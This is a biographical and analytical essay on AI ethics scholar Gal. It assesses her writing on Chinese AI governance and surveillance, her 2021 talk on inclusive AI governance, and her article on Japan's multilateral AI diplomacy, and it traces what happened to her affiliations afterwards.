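Gal described Chinese authorities as receptive to public complaints about privacy and strict with offenders, using "sharp-toothed enforcement mechanisms". Services that broke the Cybersecurity Law or the national standard on personal information faced suspension or a ban. She considered China more proactive than Western countries in curbing breaches of medical privacy.

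There is good evidence that public pressure worked against companies. According to MERICS, a visitor sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou in 2019 for introducing facial recognition at its entrance, and won. The same year, users protested against ZAO, an app that put their faces into film clips, and regulators ordered its owner to make changes. The comparison with the West is less convincing. Healthcare accounted for 60 percent of the data breaches reported in China in 2017 and 2018, and one of the articles Gal cites is about technology companies' failure to stop medical leaks.

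The news reports behind her praise of enforcement are also about apps, and they describe the government disciplining companies rather than itself. In her section on smart cities, where people scanned their faces to board the subway or get toilet paper, Gal acknowledged that privacy laws "do not limit the government's access to and use of private data". She added that China lagged behind other countries in this respect.

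Gal should have given this limit more weight in her conclusion. She finds more similarities than differences between countries and writes, "We're all in the same boat, using very similar oars." That is fair for leaked hospital records or unequal schools, but much less so for surveillance, where the state is the user and the privacy laws do not bind it.

Creemers explains why similar principles can lead to such different results. He argues that in Party ideology, society follows objective laws, as nature does, and only the Party understands them well enough to guide the country. AI would help it discover these laws and correct social problems. In this view, individual rights are valid only as long as they don't obstruct the Party's programme. He points out that a single paragraph of China's 2017 AI plan recommends AI both for improving public services and for detecting shifts in the public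 mood to keep society stable. The national governance principles mention human rights, but MERICS warns against reading this as support for liberal democracy.

The most serious omission concerns Xinjiang, where the government has detained Uighurs and other Muslim minorities in camps. MERICS estimates that the camps hold a million people or more. Gal gives the region one sentence, on facial recognition for racial profiling, then adds that many other countries also profile people, though on a smaller scale. Nesta is blunter in its own introduction, calling parts of the government's use of AI "profoundly alarming". Several Chinese surveillance projects required equipment that could detect Uighurs, and even Alibaba developed software that could.

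Gal's discussion of bias cannot account for software that picks out Uighurs for the police. She describes China's population as largely homogeneous and mentions dialects and the divide between city and countryside. In those cases, a system treats a group worse because its designers had poor data or overlooked that group, and better data would help. The police software does what its buyers want, and making it more accurate would make it more dangerous.

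Her essay therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the one it draws. It shows that Chinese officials, companies and scholars were discussing AI ethics seriously, but not that the discussion could restrain the state. MERICS cites it for the practical focus of the Chinese documents. Her advice to bring China into international talks still holds up reasonably well. MERICS also wants Europe to engage with Chinese researchers and officials, but with great caution and while opposing the use and export of AI surveillance.

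### From principles to action

Gal predicted that China would make "further progress from principles to action" and would explore further how its philosophy applies to AI. The second prediction came true quickly, at least on paper. The national governance committee's Ethical Norms of 2021 call for "human–computer harmony and friendliness", according to Di Toro. They also make humans ultimately responsible and call for "people-centered" AI. These provisions add harmony to the human-centred approach without replacing it, but they don't explain how developers should build harmony into AI.

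Progress towards action has been uneven. By 2021 Chinese authorities had issued about a dozen policies, standards and assessment criteria for medical AI, and after the ZAO affair they required online services to label audio and video made with deep learning. Draft rules on humanlike AI from December 2025 would go further by forbidding companies to design services that make users dependent. These measures are more concrete than the 2019 principles, but they mainly restrict companies.

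Ethical review, the central idea of Article 10, had barely begun to work in 2021. MERICS found that technology companies developed most of the AI in Chinese healthcare and that existing review committees had no authority over those companies. In several provinces and cities, the committees had no one with technical knowledge of AI. China's ethics-review measures of 2026 will achieve little if the main developers can avoid review or the reviewers don't understand the systems. They also won't address the worst abuses unless they cover what the police buy.

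## Cambridge, Singapore and an article on Japan's diplomacy, from 2021

When Gal left the United Nations at the end of 2020, her main public affiliation became an associate fellowship that she had held for about two years at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The centre opened in 2016 and brings together researchers from different disciplines to study the opportunities and risks of AI, now and over the coming decades. The University of Cambridge's *Artificial intelligence governance, ethics and foresight* credits the centre's research and lobbying with changing how governments and companies worldwide govern AI, though this is the university's account of its own influence.

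British research centres usually give the title of associate fellow to someone whose main job is elsewhere. Gal kept her fellowship while working in Tokyo and then at the UN.

The evidence that the fellowship overlapped with her time at Keio is good but indirect. The World Governments Summit lists both posts in an undated biography. The biography's web address contains a number that, read as a common type of computer timestamp, gives 31 January 2019, two months before the Keio post ended. The OECD lists the fellowship alongside her UN job. By March 2021, the collection by Ema and colleagues listed Cambridge as her only affiliation.

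Her biography in the same collection also lists a visiting research fellowship at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies, a graduate school and think tank for security and foreign policy at Singapore's Nanyang Technological University. The OECD profile does not mention Singapore, so the fellowship probably began around the time she left the UN. Its subject and length are unknown. Her employer in 2021 is also unknown, because neither fellowship was necessarily a paid job.

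### Boards and networks

Gal also had several advisory roles, including founding editor and editorial board member of *AI and Ethics*, a Springer journal launched in October 2020 after at least five years of preparation. MacIntyre, Medsker and Moriarty welcomed its first readers in *Past the tipping point?* (2020). Gal did not sign that editorial, so "founding editor" may mean that she belonged to the first board rather than that she ran the journal.

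She sat on the executive committee of the Beijing Academy of AI's AI4SDGs Cooperation Network, which promotes AI for the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. She also advised the Verifiability Node, part of a publicly funded British research programme on trustworthy autonomous systems. Verification, which was also an issue in her work on IEEE P7009, means showing, by proof or systematic testing, that a machine does what its specification requires.

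The Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, lists Gal as a former adviser to its AI & Equality Initiative. Wendell Wallach and Anja Kaspersen set up the initiative because they thought AI was deepening inequality and that talk of "AI ethics" could distract people from the problem.

These titles show that institutions in several countries wanted her advice, but not how much work she did for any of them.

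### A talk on who gets to govern AI

Gal's best-documented public appearance from this period was at the International Congress for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence (ICGAI). Wallach and his colleagues had spent years planning the congress, which was meant to help the many bodies working on AI rules cooperate. The pandemic forced them to postpone a 2020 meeting in Prague only weeks beforehand. They moved the event online, and the first session was on 23 March 2021, according to Carnegie Council's *ICGAI* (2021).

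Carnegie Council's *Catalyzing Cooperation* (2021) includes her full talk. She said that many experts, including her, worried that AI governance was not going in the best direction. She called exclusion its most pressing problem. Organisers tend to assume that agreement gets harder with each added participant, so a few like-minded countries settle the terms first, and others can join later if they accept them.

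Gal called this a misconception. She warned that the initiatives could become "walled regulatory gardens" by the time countries from the Global South asked to join. The phrase refers to internet access in developing countries, where she said walled gardens had stifled progress more than open access had. She gave no example, but Facebook's Free Basics fits the description. It offered free access to a small selection of websites instead of the whole internet, and India effectively banned it in 2016.

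She proposed a decentralised system in which many initiatives coexist, cooperate and give equal consideration to different approaches. She said that treating Western norms as international standards was "unreasonable and risky", particularly for the Global South.

Earlier that day Gal had moderated a panel with several existing bodies, and despite her argument she praised the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), a group of governments and experts that France and Canada had initiated, for becoming more inclusive. The next speaker, Raja Chatila, who co-chaired one of GPAI's working groups, explained that countries had to accept the OECD's AI principles to join, a practice Gal had just criticised.

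Her proposal also leaves open who would settle conflicts between initiatives. Xue Lan, who chaired China's national committee on AI governance, shared her dislike of "small circles" of countries that exclude others. But he thought governments needed to sort out the overlap between so many bodies with no clear hierarchy. Wallach feared a "cacophony of competing voices". If two initiatives set incompatible rules for the same product, its maker has to choose one market or build two versions. Gal's article on Japan, published the same month, gives an example of the consequences this can have.

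### Five ways AI has entered Japanese life

"Japan's Role in Multilateralism on AI Governance" examines whether Japan can keep its unusual relationship with AI at home while helping to write international rules. Gal wrote it for Ema's collection, whose contributors had about a month to write over the New Year holidays. She first describes five kinds of ties between Japanese society and AI.

The religious ties are based on the techno-animism she had described in her Oxford chapter. At a temple in Kyoto, an android called Mindar delivers Buddhist sermons. The makers of Kiyomori, a humanoid robot, took it to a Shinto shrine, where it prayed beside the shrine maidens for its own safety and the success of the industry.

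Her most striking cultural example is the more than 3,700 people who had sought certificates of marriage to a holographic assistant modelled on the virtual singer Hatsune Miku. Gal calls this a "pinnacle" of cultural integration, and it is an extreme case. The device's maker issued the certificates, which had no legal force, and the 3,700 were about one in every 34,000 people in Japan.

Gal argues that many Japanese people accept AI socially, as someone to talk to. Microsoft's chatbot Rinna, modelled on a schoolgirl, became a celebrity for its conversation. Another Microsoft chatbot, Shibuya Mirai, has the character of a seven-year-old boy and helps people in Tokyo's Shibuya Ward use local services. The ward gave it official residency in 2017.

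Gal finds a more formal version of this acceptance in the 2017 guidelines of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence. Most of the guidelines tell the society's members how to behave, but Article 9 requires AI itself to follow the same rules "in order to become a member or a quasi-member of society". Members must respect privacy, for instance, so a home robot should not pass on what it overhears.

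Gal reads Article 9 as giving AI a chance to join society if it behaves well. That is a fair reading, and few other codes contain anything similar. But a robot cannot decide to join a professional code, so in practice the duty falls on the people who build it. The article may therefore be less unusual than it sounds. It also expresses a scholarly association's view, not Japanese law or public opinion.

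The political ties centre on Society 5.0, which Gal again contrasts with the Cabinet Office's warning against relying too much on AI. Keio professor Takehiro Ohya explained the warning and the emphasis on "human-centric" AI as attempts to move closer to Western views. If he is right, Japan wrote some of its domestic principles partly for a foreign audience.

The economic motive is the least distinctive. Japan's population fell by 0.22 percent in the year to October 2019, its ninth straight year of decline, and large-scale immigration was politically contentious. Robots and AI could fill some of the vacant jobs. But Japan was much stronger in hardware than in AI research, and produced only around 2 percent of published AI papers as of 2019.

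### Isolation or too much agreement

Gal then lists Japan's international work. Japan helped draft the OECD's AI recommendations, adopted in May 2019. These became the basis for the AI principles that the G20, a group of large economies, agreed the next month in Tsukuba, Japan. Gal credits Japan with a key role in writing the G20 principles and presenting them to the other members. In GPAI, Japan had a seat on the steering committee and co-chaired the group on the future of work. It was also an observer on the Council of Europe's AI committee and paid for one of the committee's publications. In 2020 alone, it issued joint statements on technology with the United States, the European Union and India.

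She sees two ways for this to go wrong. The first is isolation, as with Japan's mobile phones. Japan rushed to build its own third-generation network, and other countries then settled on a different standard. Japanese phones became hard to sell abroad, and foreign phones worked badly in Japan. The Japanese call this the Galápagos syndrome, after the islands where animals evolved in isolation. The trouble actually began with the previous generation of networks, in the 1990s, which ran on a standard that only Japan used. This makes the example more worrying, because Japan's engineers had drifted away from the world market over many years without anyone deciding to leave it.

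The second danger, in Gal's view, was that Japan could marginalise its own heritage by following the mostly Western international consensus on AI too closely. Foreign governments might one day object to romantic holograms or childlike chatbots and demand changes inside Japan as a condition of its influence abroad. Gal saw no such clash yet and concluded that "for now, this balancing act has proven viable."

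She perhaps makes the consensus sound more foreign to Japan than it was, since Japan helped write the rules and was therefore less likely to be surprised by them. Its communications ministry had drafted nine principles for AI research by 2017 for discussion in the G7 and the OECD. Yoichi Iida, who represented Japan in these forums, played a crucial part in the OECD principles, according to the Atlantic Council's *AI Connect II webinar*.

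In a commentary in the same collection, Ema describes a different gap, between Japan's officials and its companies. Small, government-led groups of experts settle questions of value and present the results abroad, while companies at home show very little sensitivity to fairness, accountability and transparency. This complicates Gal's picture of one national culture facing the West. It also recalls the question Gal raised at ICGAI about who gets to take part, as women made up only 13.8 percent of the members behind the 2019 principles.

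### How the balance has held

Events since 2021 mostly support Gal's favourable judgement of Japan's diplomacy. In 2023 Japan chaired the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, and launched the Hiroshima AI Process. By the end of the year the group had agreed on guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that build the most advanced AI. Its measures include testing systems for serious risks and helping users recognise AI-generated content. Japan, which had previously taken part in other countries' initiatives, was now leading one.

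The work also continued the consensus she described. At the Internet Governance Forum's *Open Forum #30 High-level review of AI governance* (2025), Iida called the 2019 OECD principles a robust foundation for national and international governance. Another speaker said that companies must now show openly how they are putting such principles into practice.

Japan's AI Promotion Act of May 2025 avoids both dangers Gal identified. It requires the government to write guidelines in line with international norms, which guards against another Galápagos. But it sets no fines for companies that ignore them, so Japan has not copied the European Union, whose AI Act of 2024 is binding and carries heavy penalties. Japan's economy ministry had already decided in 2021 that binding rules for all AI systems were unnecessary for the time being.

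Neither development tests her main worry, however. The Hiroshima code covers powerful general-purpose systems and has little to do with robot priests or holographic wives. Japan and Europe have disagreed about how strictly to regulate companies, an economic question that Gal's religious and cultural evidence does little to explain. The balance may have lasted because negotiators rarely discussed the parts of Japanese AI that she thought most likely to cause trouble. The clash could still happen, since regulators have begun to write rules for companion chatbots. But these chatbots are now popular in many countries, so Japan would no longer be the exception.

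### Where the dated record stops

The last dated record of Gal's work is from October 2021, when Farrell and colleagues presented a paper on P7009 that listed her affiliation as Cambridge. No later post, paper or public statement of hers had been found as of December 2026. Wallace cited the 2021 paper when the finished standard came out in 2024, but did not say whether Gal was still vice-chair.

Websites that appear to describe her current work contradict one another. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence still describes her as working at Keio, which she left in 2019. The OECD still places her at the UN, which she left in 2020. Its page also has a disclaimer on behalf of GPAI, which merged with the OECD's AI work only in 2024, so the OECD has probably updated the page without changing her biography. The Carnegie Council changed one line to call her a former adviser, but gives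 no date for the change or for the Cambridge and Singapore posts it still lists as current.

An old biography is good evidence of where someone worked when they or their employer wrote it, but not of where they work now, because organisations keep such pages online for years and rarely ask the person to check them. Gal may still be an associate fellow at Cambridge, or she may have moved to a company or government job that leaves few public traces, so the long gap in the public record does not show that she has left the field.
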